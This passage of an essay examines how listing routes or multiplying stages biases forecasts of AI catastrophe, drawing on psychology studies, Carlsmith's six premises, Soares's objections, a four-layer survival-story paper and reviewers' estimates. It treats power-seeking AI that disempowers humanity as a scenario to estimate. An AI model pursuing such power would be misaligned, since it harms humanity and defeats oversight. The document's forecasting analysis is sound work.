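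Adelstein discussed the stages with Harms, accepted his paraphrase of them and clarified several points. He also defended his 2.6% estimate in the Doom Debates podcast episode *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (10 February 2026), in which the host, Liron Shapira, accused him of the same fallacy.

Harms proposed replacing the five stages with two: whether humanity builds superintelligence and, if it does, whether things still turn out fine. Adelstein's last four probabilities multiply to 2.9%, which implies a 97% chance that humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe even if it builds superintelligent agents. Harms thought that anyone who puts the risk below 5% in that case is overconfident or uninformed. If Adelstein considered the second stage without using those four numbers and found 97% too high, he would have to revise either that judgement or at least one of the four.

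## Why listing more routes can push an estimate up

Max Harms criticised Adelstein's 2.6% estimate partly because its five stages left out some routes to catastrophe. A forecaster can close such a gap by listing the missing routes and adding up their probabilities. This makes the argument disjunctive, meaning that any one of the listed routes is enough for the outcome. But people tend to give a higher total when routes are listed separately, even if they already knew about every route. This unpacking effect can make an estimate too high.

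### How a list adds support

In Tversky and Koehler's theory, an event's estimated probability is its share of the total support for the event and its alternative. *Support Theory* predicts that listing the forms of the event raises the estimate, while listing the forms of the alternative lowers it. A list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and draw their attention to ones they had already considered.

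Suppose a forecaster judges the evidence for survival to be 19 times as strong as the evidence for catastrophe, and that listing the routes to either outcome doubles the support for that outcome.

| What the question lists | Support for catastrophe | Support for survival | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 95 | 5.0% |
| Routes to catastrophe | 10 | 95 | 9.5% |
| Ways of surviving | 5 | 190 | 2.6% |
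| Both | 10 | 190 | 5.0% |

Her evidence is the same in every row, but one list gives nearly four times the risk that the other does.

Tversky and Koehler found the effect when they asked about causes of death. People gave a higher probability to death from heart disease, cancer or other natural causes than to death from natural causes, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Some people might have taken the list as a hint that these causes were common, so another experiment used a number that couldn't be taken as a hint. The researchers asked people to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's own phone number. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

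Doctors also judge a group of diagnoses more likely when some of them are listed by name. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put the last at 50%. The others saw the same list with appendicitis and two more diagnoses added. They gave these three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, and put gastroenteritis at 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

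Totals can go much higher when people judge each possibility on its own. Redelmeier and colleagues described a man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians and asked each to estimate the probability of only one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. These add up to 164%, and each was higher than the frequency in the medical literature. But when one group of medical students estimated the chance that the same man would survive his hospital stay and another the chance that he would die during it, the two averages added up to 99%. Estimates can therefore satisfy complementarity with two possibilities and still add up to far more than 100% with four.

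### Branches missing from a diagram

A short list has the opposite problem, because people don't allow enough for what it leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978) with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some people saw a version with three of the main branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw.

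If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved those failures to "all other problems". The table gives the results from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account by the same researchers.

| People and missing branches | "Other" in the full diagram | What "other" should have become | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starter, ignition and mischief missing | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
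| Students; battery, fuel and engine missing | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; starter, ignition and mischief missing | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues called the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because with the same branches missing, the mechanics made about 40% of the adjustment they should have made, while the students made 16%. But the mechanics still fell well short, and only 29 of them took part.

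When people divide 100 starting failures among possible causes, their answers don't show how often they think cars fail to start. In a second study that also measured this, people who saw the shortened diagrams judged starting failure less likely overall. Forecasters who estimate AI risk from a short list may underestimate it in the same way, even if the list ends with "something else".

People also judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches, although the diagram contained no new problems. Adding detail had only small effects. Someone listing AI risks might therefore limit the unpacking effect by grouping variations of a scenario under one heading instead of giving each its own.

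### A pull towards equal shares

Forgetfulness is not the only explanation for these results. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) also tested whether people were unsure which problems belonged in which branch, and whether the diagram's credibility mattered. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) argued that such explanations could not fully account for the bias. It proposed that people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

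A question's wording can suggest categories without listing them. In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich compared two kinds of wording. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities and a starting point of 1/2, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of 1/7. They found that estimates differed even when people had some relevant information. After people read part of a job applicant's recommendation letter, their median estimate of the applicant's chances was 40% with the first kind of wording and 23% with the second.

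Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans. They mostly confirmed the effect on probability estimates, but it was weaker. They found no consistent effect on which of two gambles people chose.

The pull towards equal shares works like the pull towards 50% in a multi-step argument. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models it as a mixture of what a person believes and an equal share for each category. If k of the n categories are forms of catastrophe, a simple version is:

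stated probability = (1 − λ) × p + λ × k/n

Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 10%, and λ is 0.25.

| Categories in the question | Equal share for catastrophe | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; survival | 1/2 | 20.0% |
| Five routes to catastrophe; survival | 5/6 | 28.3% |
| Catastrophe; five ways of surviving | 1/6 | 11.7% |

Each of the three answers adds up to 100% with its corresponding probability of survival, so checking for consistency within one question would miss the bias. Only comparing answers to questions that divide the risk differently would reveal it.

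Fox and Clemen found that the bias is weaker in people who know more about the subject, which would mean a smaller λ for AI specialists. But they also found it in leading experts on decision analysis, whose work includes helping others estimate probabilities.

### Lists that lower an estimate

According to Tversky and Koehler's theory, a list cannot reduce an event's support, but some lists do. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports an experiment in which 162 students were told about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some estimated how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Others estimated how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets".

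Across several questions like this, the average estimate was 56% with no example, 57% with a typical example, such as tarantulas, and 45% with an atypical one, such as horses. Hating "horses or some other pet" is the same as hating some pet, so it cannot be less likely. In earlier work, Hadjichristidis and others had similarly found that people gave a lower probability to death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to death from a natural cause. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, again found that typical examples made no difference and atypical ones lowered the estimate.

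In six studies, Redden and Frederick's *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011) found that a longer description could make an event seem less likely, especially when the details already came easily to mind. The extra detail makes the event seem more complicated, which people take as a sign that it is less likely.

A question that asks about AI causing extinction through some far-fetched accident "or in any other way" could produce a lower estimate than one that just asks about AI causing extinction. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggested that people may average the support for different examples when they judge by resemblance, and add it when they think about frequencies. When they average, a weak example would lower the estimate. This can happen only while the forecaster is forming a single estimate. If she gives each route its own probability and adds them up, an extra route can only raise the total.

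### Experts who imagine many futures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked experts' political forecasts for about two decades. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes experiments in which experts worked through detailed scenarios, including ones about the future of Canada and Japan. After imagining many ways events could unfold, the experts gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The exercise inflated the totals more for the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas and usually forecast better, than for hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea.

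This may be the downside of a habit that otherwise helps foxes. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that after a surprising result, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. A person who readily takes new evidence seriously may also take an imagined future seriously, whereas a hedgehog can dismiss any scenario that conflicts with her big idea. A good forecasting record may therefore do little to stop a long list of plausible AI catastrophes from raising someone's estimate.

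### Lists of routes to AI catastrophe

Some lists start from the assumption that the catastrophe has happened. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) asks readers to imagine that within about a decade the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has gone very badly, and considers scenarios that could have led there. The students with the car diagram were also explaining failures that had already occurred. Assuming the outcome is a good way to find overlooked routes, but it provides no estimate of how likely any of them is, even when a scenario explains the assumed outcome convincingly.

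AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala's 2018 chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* contains one of the most systematic lists of how AI could cause a catastrophe. The list covers several ways AI might become dangerously capable, several ways it might gain autonomy, and different points at which it might turn against humanity. A forecaster could easily misuse a list like this by treating every combination as a separate route and adding up the probabilities. For example, four categories with three options each give 81 combinations. If she is unwilling to put any of them below 1%, her total will be at least 81%.

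Routes can also overlap. For two routes, the rule is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2023) argues that AI has many advantages over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of them could be enough for it to outperform people quickly. Suppose someone gives each of ten such advantages a 5% chance of being enough. The chance that at least one is enough is 50% if at most one can be enough, about 40% if they are independent, and only 5% if either all of them are enough or none are. Many of AI's advantages come from engineers' ability to improve software and run it on more computers, so adding their probabilities would count much of the same possibility several times.

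Nate Soares, who criticised Carlsmith for multiplying too many steps, has made a disjunctive argument himself. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), he put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He listed about fifteen things that have to go right for humanity to survive, and a failure at any of them could lead to ruin. For example, a leading organisation needs enough time to make its AI safe, and its managers need to be able to tell real solutions from fake ones.

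Soares did not give the items probabilities and combine them. He acknowledged that they are linked, mainly because a civilisation competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others. He concluded that the chance of survival is higher than the product of the chances of solving each problem, and that listing more problems could never push it below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. If he put that chance at 5%, and a competent humanity were sure to succeed, the risk could not exceed 95% however long the list became. The limit on how far a list can inflate the estimate therefore depends on his judgement of human competence.

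A commenter made a different objection, that the post assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass, citing AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook centuries of human play at the board game Go after about three days of practising against itself. Even if he is right, a forecaster estimating a route's probability needs to include its last step. If there is a 30% chance that researchers fail to make AI safe and a 50% chance that the AI then defeats humanity, the route's probability is 15%. A forecaster who labels the route "alignment fails" could easily write down 30% instead.

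### Separating a repaired gap from an inflated total

A long list of routes can both correct an estimate and inflate it. Suppose a forecaster estimates the probability of catastrophe at 10%, without dividing it into parts, and the probability of survival at 90%. She then lists eight routes to catastrophe that cannot happen together, and her estimates for them total 24%. Added to her 90% for survival, that makes 114%, so at least one of her estimates must be wrong. She needs to find out how much of the extra 14 points comes from routes she had overlooked.

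She can start by asking herself which routes she had in mind when she answered 10%. Suppose there were three, and her new estimates for them add up to 16%. She was already counting these routes, so the 6 extra points can't come from filling a gap in coverage. They may come from the unpacking effect, though thinking about each route separately could also have given her better reasons to worry. The five new routes add the other 8 points, and some of that belongs in her estimate. She can check the 8% by giving the five a single probability as a group. If she says 5%, adding that to her original 10% gives 15%, which is easier to defend than either 10% or 24%.

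This works best if she writes down the routes before estimating the overall probability. Once she has read about a route, she may wrongly believe she had been thinking of it all along.

She can also list the ways humanity might survive, in the same detail and without overlap. If their probabilities add up to 126%, listing has probably inflated both sides, since she originally gave survival 90%. Together with the 24% from her first list, the total is then 150%. If listing inflated both sides by the same proportion, the risk is 24/150, or 16%. If the ways of surviving add up to 76% instead, the two lists total 100% and are consistent, as they would be if she had discovered real dangers and become less confident of survival. She must estimate the survival probabilities before comparing them with the first list, or she may choose numbers that make the total 100%.

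Carlsmith faced this choice on a small scale when he suggested adding one or two percentage points in total for the three kinds of AI system that his six premises left out. Adding one or two points for each kind would have given 3 to 6 points, which could exceed the 5.1% from his premises. His single figure may be too low for the same reason that students gave too little probability to "all other problems", but three separate figures could easily have been too high.

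## Which side of the argument is made to need every step

A forecaster can make an outcome look too unlikely by multiplying the probabilities of many steps, or too likely by listing many routes to it. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether the forecaster treats catastrophe or survival as the outcome that needs every step. Carlsmith treated catastrophe as that outcome, even when he turned his premises into claims about survival.

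### Soares's objection to the positive version

In Carlsmith's positive version, humanity avoids the catastrophe if any one of the claims is true. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares pointed out that this case for survival is disjunctive, so middling answers make survival look very likely. If each of n claims has a 50% chance of being true when the earlier ones are false, the chance that at least one is true is:

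1 − 1/2ⁿ = (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ

If avoiding catastrophe requires every claim to hold, a forecaster who gives each one 50% puts catastrophe at 63/64 (98.4%) for six claims and 7/8 (87.5%) for three. If she instead gave 50% to each of Carlsmith's original premises, which must all hold for catastrophe to occur, she would put it at 1/64 or 1/8. Soares wrote that it was "no consolation" to him that a conjunctive 5% had turned into a disjunctive 95%. He feared that Carlsmith's final figure depended on which side of the argument had to meet every condition.

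His remedy was to write a conjunctive case for survival as well, and then try to reconcile it with the conjunctive case for catastrophe. In his example, humanity needs three things to reach 2070 alive: at least 20 years to prepare, a technical alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research culture that is competent and takes alignment seriously. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%:

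0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225

Soares said that these were not his own numbers, and that he only wanted to show what such an argument feels like.

His argument can also be worded in terms of catastrophe. Humanity fails to survive if it has less than 20 years, if it has the time but alignment is not easy, or if it has the time and alignment is easy but the research culture is not good enough. The probabilities of these three cases are 50%, 12.5% and 15%, which add up to 77.5%.

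Carlsmith's three-premise argument and Soares's therefore divide the question differently, and each has two wordings. The table shows the risk that two forecasters would get from these four versions. One answers 50% to every claim, and the other is sceptical of everything and answers 10%.

| Claims the forecaster judges | When catastrophe follows | Risk if she always answers 50% | Risk if she always answers 10% |
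|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's three premises | All three are true | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| The same premises, negated | All three are false | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| Soares's three conditions | At least one is false | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| The same conditions, negated | At least one is true | 87.5% | 27.1% |

The sceptic's estimate depends heavily on the wording, so Carlsmith's positive version is a useful check on it. The forecaster who always answers 50% gets the same risk from both wordings of an argument. Her estimate changes only when she switches from Carlsmith's way of dividing the argument to Soares's, which raises it from 12.5% to 87.5%.

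Soares's division of the argument pushes a forecaster towards predicting catastrophe as strongly as Carlsmith's pushes her towards predicting survival, which is a good reason to compare the two rather than replace one with the other.

### Whether survival needs all three conditions

Carlsmith found the example helpful, but he replied to Soares that the result would depend mainly on how likely it is that humanity needs all three things, and that this probability "pretty clearly shouldn't be 100%". Humanity might survive even if powerful AI arrives within 20 years, and a research community that is not especially competent might still solve an easy version of the problem.

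His objection requires another term in the calculation:

P(survival) = P(all three) × P(survival given all three) + P(not all three) × P(survival given not all three)

Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of surviving if all three conditions hold. Its overall chance of surviving then depends heavily on its chance if at least one condition fails.

| Chance of survival if at least one condition fails | Total chance of survival |
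|---|---|
| 0% | 21% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 95% | 95% |

All four rows use the same 22.5% for the three conditions. Someone who accepts that figure can agree with Soares that survival is unlikely or with Carlsmith that it is about 95% likely. But to agree with Carlsmith, she has to believe that meeting the conditions makes no difference to humanity's chances.

If the three conditions are independent, there is a 45% chance that exactly one fails, which is twice the chance that all of them hold. There is a 27.5% chance that two fail and a 5% chance that all three do. Suppose the chance of survival is 95% when all three conditions hold, 60% when one fails, 20% when two fail, and 5% when all three fail. The total chance of survival is then 54%, and half of it comes from futures in which exactly one condition fails. An argument that treats all three conditions as necessary would count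 those futures as catastrophes.

Soares's first condition also has a sharp cutoff, although 19 years of preparation can hardly be much worse than 21. He did tell Carlsmith that humanity's odds would be much better if powerful AI arrived only after 2070. But a factor can greatly affect survival even if no particular amount of it is necessary.

AI progress since Soares wrote has made 50% look too high for the first condition. At 10%, the chance that all three hold falls to 4.5%. Humanity's overall chance of survival is then 52% if it has a 50% chance when the conditions don't all hold, and 14% if it has a 10% chance. A forecaster who thinks 20 years of preparation are unlikely therefore learns little from multiplying the three numbers, and needs to work out how humanity might survive with less time.

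Carlsmith also had trouble with assigning a probability to the claim that humanity "needs" the three things. It could mean the probability that one's own estimate of doom should be close to 100% without them, but he disliked assigning probabilities to probabilities. As one alternative, he considered having a forecaster predict what she would conclude after thinking about the question longer.

He also suggested a different argument with only two steps. A forecaster first estimates the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, and then the chance that Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are right to think that doom would be very likely in that case. Suppose she treats the first step as certain and gives the pessimists a 30% chance of being right. If the risk is 90% when they are right and 5% when they are wrong, her total is:

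0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5% = 30.5%

Her final estimate is far above Carlsmith's 5%, even though she thinks the pessimists are probably wrong. The calculation addresses one reason the answers to Carlsmith's six premises might be linked, but it depends heavily on how much she trusts one group.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions as bounds

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it. A list of conditions is sufficient if the outcome must happen whenever all of them hold. These definitions determine what the product of an argument's probabilities can tell a forecaster:

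If the list is sufficient: P(outcome) ≥ P(every condition holds)

If the list is necessary: P(outcome) ≤ P(every condition holds)

In the first case, the outcome might also happen in other ways, so the product is a lower bound. In the second, something else might still prevent the outcome, so the product is an upper bound.

Soares wrote that humanity needs all three of his conditions to survive. If so, the chance of survival is at most 22.5%, the product of the three probabilities, and the risk is at least 77.5%. If the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, the chance of survival is at least 22.5%, and the risk is at most 77.5%. If they are both necessary and sufficient, the chance of survival is exactly 22.5%. If they are neither, the product gives no bound.

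Carlsmith's six premises are sufficient for catastrophe, because the last one is that the disempowerment of humanity is an existential catastrophe. Their product of 5.1% is therefore a lower bound on the risk. Carlsmith treated the bound as fairly close to the full risk, writing that he would feel "a *lot* less worried" about the next half-century if he learned that one or more of the premises were false. Soares thought the bound was much too low to serve as an estimate.

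If each outcome required every step on its list, catastrophe would have at most a 5.1% chance and survival at most a 22.5% chance. These add up to only 27.6%, but one of the two outcomes must happen, so anyone who accepts both sets of numbers must accept that at least one outcome can happen without every step on its list. If the steps on each list are sufficient but not all necessary, the numbers don't conflict, but the risk could be anywhere from 5.1% to 77.5%.

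To narrow that range, a forecaster has to consider how AI might develop. Carlsmith's positive version assumes that the failure of any one premise is enough to prevent the catastrophe he describes. For example, a lack of strong incentives to build APS systems would have to prevent it even if safe systems were very hard to build.

Soares's argument depends on equally strong claims in the other direction. One is that having less than 20 years leads to catastrophe even if alignment is easy and the researchers are competent. Another is that if alignment is not easy, more than 20 years of competent research will still fail to solve it. These claims each need their own defence, and a forecaster who believes that catastrophe is the default may accept them too quickly.

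### Carlsmith's "true conjunctiveness"

Carlsmith used "true conjunctiveness" to mean the number of separate things an argument really requires, as in his example of the lottery, the lightning and the shark. He thought it took "discriminating taste" to divide an argument in a way that matches this number and captures the links between the parts. When a chief executive presents an overly specific plan for making a company succeed, the steps are more closely linked than they look, because the executive chose the plan and can push the company to follow it. An outsider might miss these links and multiply the chances of each step as if they were independent.

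Soares agreed that some arguments are naturally conjunctive and others naturally disjunctive. According to a summary of his reply, he thought survival requires many things to go right, but Carlsmith had given a disjunctive argument for it. He expected this to raise Carlsmith's estimate of survival greatly unless Carlsmith was very good at giving extreme conditional probabilities, and he saw no sign of that skill in the report.

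It is hard to tell how conjunctive an argument really is, because the number of steps can depend on how finely one divides the events. The dam in the earlier example fails if two things happen, a major flood comes and the wall does not hold, but it lasts fifty years only if it survives each of the fifty.

Both descriptions are correct, and a coherent engineer would get the same answer from each. In practice, she might just as easily say 10% for failure over fifty years as 99% for survival in any one year. But a 99% chance of surviving each year, given survival up to then, implies a 39% risk of failure over the fifty years. To match her 10% estimate, she would have to say 99.8% a year.

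Survival therefore looks more conjunctive when the period is longer or more people could cause a disaster. A forecaster who imagines a single AI system going wrong will tend to think that many things must happen for catastrophe to occur. If she imagines many systems over many years, she may decide that survival requires more things to happen than catastrophe does.

### Reaching a safe state

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought it focused on the wrong side. He compared the future of AI to a strategy board game, where players look for "win conditions", positions from which they are confident of winning. Lifland wanted to ask whether humanity would reach a state in which disaster had become extremely unlikely, whereas Carlsmith had asked whether it would avoid disaster.

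For example, the main developers might agree to slow down, use safe AI to stop others from building dangerous systems, and do much more alignment research. In the end, Lifland wanted the chance that anyone would create a dangerous system and upset this balance to be close to zero.

He argued that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to think about whether a particular AI system, or set of systems, will disempower humanity. They may then forget how many developers have to refrain from deploying such a system. Suppose 20 organisations can build APS systems, and each has a 2% chance of deploying one that disempowers humanity. If these chances are independent, the chance that none of them does so is:

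0.98²⁰ = 0.67

The risk is 33%, although someone picturing one organisation might have said 2%. For this reason, Lifland thought that very high probabilities for some of Carlsmith's premises might be correct, even if they felt overconfident.

The independence assumption matters as much here as it does in a conjunctive argument for catastrophe. If all 20 organisations use the same safety method, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the risk is only 2%. A near miss at one organisation could also make the others more careful, while competition could make them all less careful. And survival would not require all 20 to refrain from building a dangerous system if some could detect and stop one built by another.

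Carlsmith agreed that it was important to reach a state in which nobody deploys AI that disempowers humanity, and said his report could have emphasised this more. But he thought estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would bring in too many other questions. People might misuse AI that does what they want, the future might be mediocre without any obvious catastrophe, or a threat unrelated to AI might ruin it. Lifland replied that even a forecaster concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

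Reaching a safe state by 2070 is a different event from avoiding catastrophe by 2070. A forecaster could, without contradiction, give catastrophe a 5% chance and a stable, safe state a 60% chance, leaving a 35% chance that humanity is alive in 2070 but not yet safe. Her 60% does not imply a 40% risk of catastrophe by 2070. For anyone concerned about what happens after 2070, though, Lifland's question takes into account a danger that Carlsmith's deadline excludes.

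The AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen also objected that a good outcome requires many things to go right, and that the failure of one of Carlsmith's premises would not guarantee a good outcome. Even without strong incentives, some people might deploy APS systems because they wanted to. Alignment might require only a little extra computing power, but companies that paid for it could gradually lose out to companies that did not. Even if alignment were solved, someone could use AI to set up a dictatorship, or humanity could permanently commit itself to bad values. Larsen preferred to map the possibilities as a tree that shows more of the requirements for both success and doom.

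His examples about weak incentives and competition may be gaps in Carlsmith's coverage, though Carlsmith did recognise the competitive problem, writing that if safety is costly, more cautious developers will be at a disadvantage unless there is strong coordination. Dictatorship and bad values fall outside the event Carlsmith was estimating, so including them would raise the total risk from AI but would not show that Carlsmith's 5% was too low.

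### Four layers of safety

In the 2025 paper on survival stories, any one of four layers of safety is enough to save humanity, as in Carlsmith's positive version. Cappelen and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because a disaster has to pass through a hole in every slice. They argue that focusing on survival makes sceptics explain their optimism and also shows that stories about survival may be just as speculative as stories about destruction.

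They compare their calculation of the risk to tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias, where a single head saves humanity. The table shows their examples, in which each probability assumes that the earlier layers have failed.

| Type of forecaster | Scientific barriers work | A ban works | AI has safe goals | People detect and disable dangerous AI | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
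| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Most hopeful about safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Most hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does. After four layers, her estimate of the probability of destruction is 6,561 times as high.

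Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because a lower estimate requires a good deal of confidence. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that scientific barriers or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI must still accept a 20% chance that it arrives. To keep the total risk below 5%, she must then give humanity more than a 75% chance of surviving it. If she puts the chance of prevention at only 50%, she must give humanity more than a 90% chance of surviving.

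The paper and Carlsmith cover different events, so a reader could consistently get 5% from his premises and 22% from the four layers without being influenced by the wording.

Soares's objection applies to this paper too, because destruction still requires every layer to fail. Asking about survival instead of the failure of each layer changes the estimates of people who doubt every story they hear, but someone who answers 50% to every question will give humanity a 15/16 chance of survival either way.

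Some of the layers are themselves conjunctive. A ban requires every country to agree, even though each has reasons to keep developing AI, and it has to last for thousands of years. Detecting and disabling dangerous systems has to work for just as long, while AI becomes more powerful and people rely on methods that can fail. Even a constant 0.1% annual risk would leave only a 37% chance of survival after 1,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues expect periods in which new abilities get ahead of existing safety measures, so the risk would sometimes be higher. A forecaster who gives this layer 50% without considering the timespan may be far too optimistic.

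The layers may also fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity is competent, in which case each layer has a 20% chance of failing. If it is not, each has an 80% chance of failing. Any one layer considered alone has a 50% chance, but the chance that all four fail is:

0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ = 0.206

That is more than three times the 6.25% you get by multiplying four 50% chances together. A forecaster has to notice such links when she estimates each layer's chance of failing, and they could be harder to notice because the paper describes the challenges facing each layer as "structurally independent".

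Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that if a forecaster has no reason to favour one possibility over another, the relationships between the layers make destruction more likely than it first appears. The estimate also depends on how the forecaster divides the possibilities. Giving each of the four layers a 50% chance of failing produces a 6.25% risk of destruction. If the forecaster instead gives equal probabilities to five outcomes (destruction, and survival through each of the four layers), the risk is 20%. Grossi adds that uncertainty about which states of the world are possible affects any such estimate.

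For the product to give the exact risk, every layer must be sufficient for survival, and humanity must have no other way to survive. Dung questioned the second requirement by describing a future with many extremely powerful AI systems. Some or all of them might have goals that conflict with humanity's, and people might be unable to control them, yet none could take over because the others would stop it. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add this as a fifth survival story. If it had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

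In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh questioned whether each layer is enough for humanity to survive. She worried about risks that build up gradually as AI spreads through connected institutions, much as banks can become fragile before a financial crisis. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming more powerful, but widespread use of weaker systems could leave society vulnerable to a shock. Humanity could then be destroyed even if the first layer held, which would make the product too low.

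Cappelen and colleagues answered that if relatively weak AI led to extinction over hundreds of years, their definition would not count scientific barriers as having worked. The first layer is therefore sufficient by definition, at least against extinction. But Dung had already warned that widening a category does not correct an estimate if the forecaster never considers the scenarios inside it. A forecaster who gives scientific barriers a 50% chance of working while thinking only about whether AI will stop improving has not allowed for Vredenburgh's slow disaster, even though the definition accounts for it.

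## What happened when reviewers and superforecasters used the same six premises

More than thirty people besides Carlsmith have put their own probabilities on his six premises. Their answers are useful for seeing where people disagree, but less useful for testing whether using six steps makes an estimate too low. That would take a second estimate from each person that doesn't depend on the six numbers, and most people only multiplied the six together.

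### The invited reviewers

Carlsmith's employer sent his draft to outside reviewers with a questionnaire. The questionnaire asked for the probability of each premise, given the earlier ones, and then for the overall probability of a catastrophe by 2070 in which all six are true. Multiplying the six premise probabilities gives the probability of the same event, so catastrophes that don't involve all six premises should not make the two figures differ.

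Some reviewers made clear that they had calculated the overall figure. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, listed the three premises on which he differed from Carlsmith and said he ended up with about 0.5%. Ben Garfinkel, answering the same questions, wrote, "My answers imply a probability of .4%."

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
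|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
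| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |

The table leaves out a second anonymous reviewer, who skipped one premise, gave mostly upper and lower limits, and put the overall probability below 0.001%. An academic economist also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public, according to Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

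Everyone except Kokotajlo and Soares stated a total within one percentage point of the product of their six premise probabilities. If they all got their totals by multiplying, the agreement doesn't test the six-step structure, just as the match between Carlsmith's versions didn't test the effect of wording.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave a total of 65%, although his six numbers multiply to 44%. He had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a worry, so he may have set his total above the product on purpose. He gave the timelines premise 77%, so a total of 65% would require the other five premises to multiply to 84%, or about 97% each, but his numbers for those five multiply to 57%.

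He may instead have included catastrophes outside the six premises, though the question excluded them. His numbers give a 33% chance that APS systems become possible but a later premise fails. To make up the difference, catastrophe would have to follow in about 64% of those cases, so the later premises would hardly matter. Lifland gave separate estimates of 30% for the six premises and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

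Two reviewers had trouble with the steps. Garfinkel found it hard to judge high-impact failure and disempowerment separately, because a trillion dollars of damage could come from a financial crash, a pandemic or a costly government policy, and some of these would be much more alarming than others. He would rather have estimated disempowerment directly. His answers of 50% and 30% for the two steps multiply to 15%, and comparing that with a direct estimate would have been a small test of whether splitting the steps changed his estimate.

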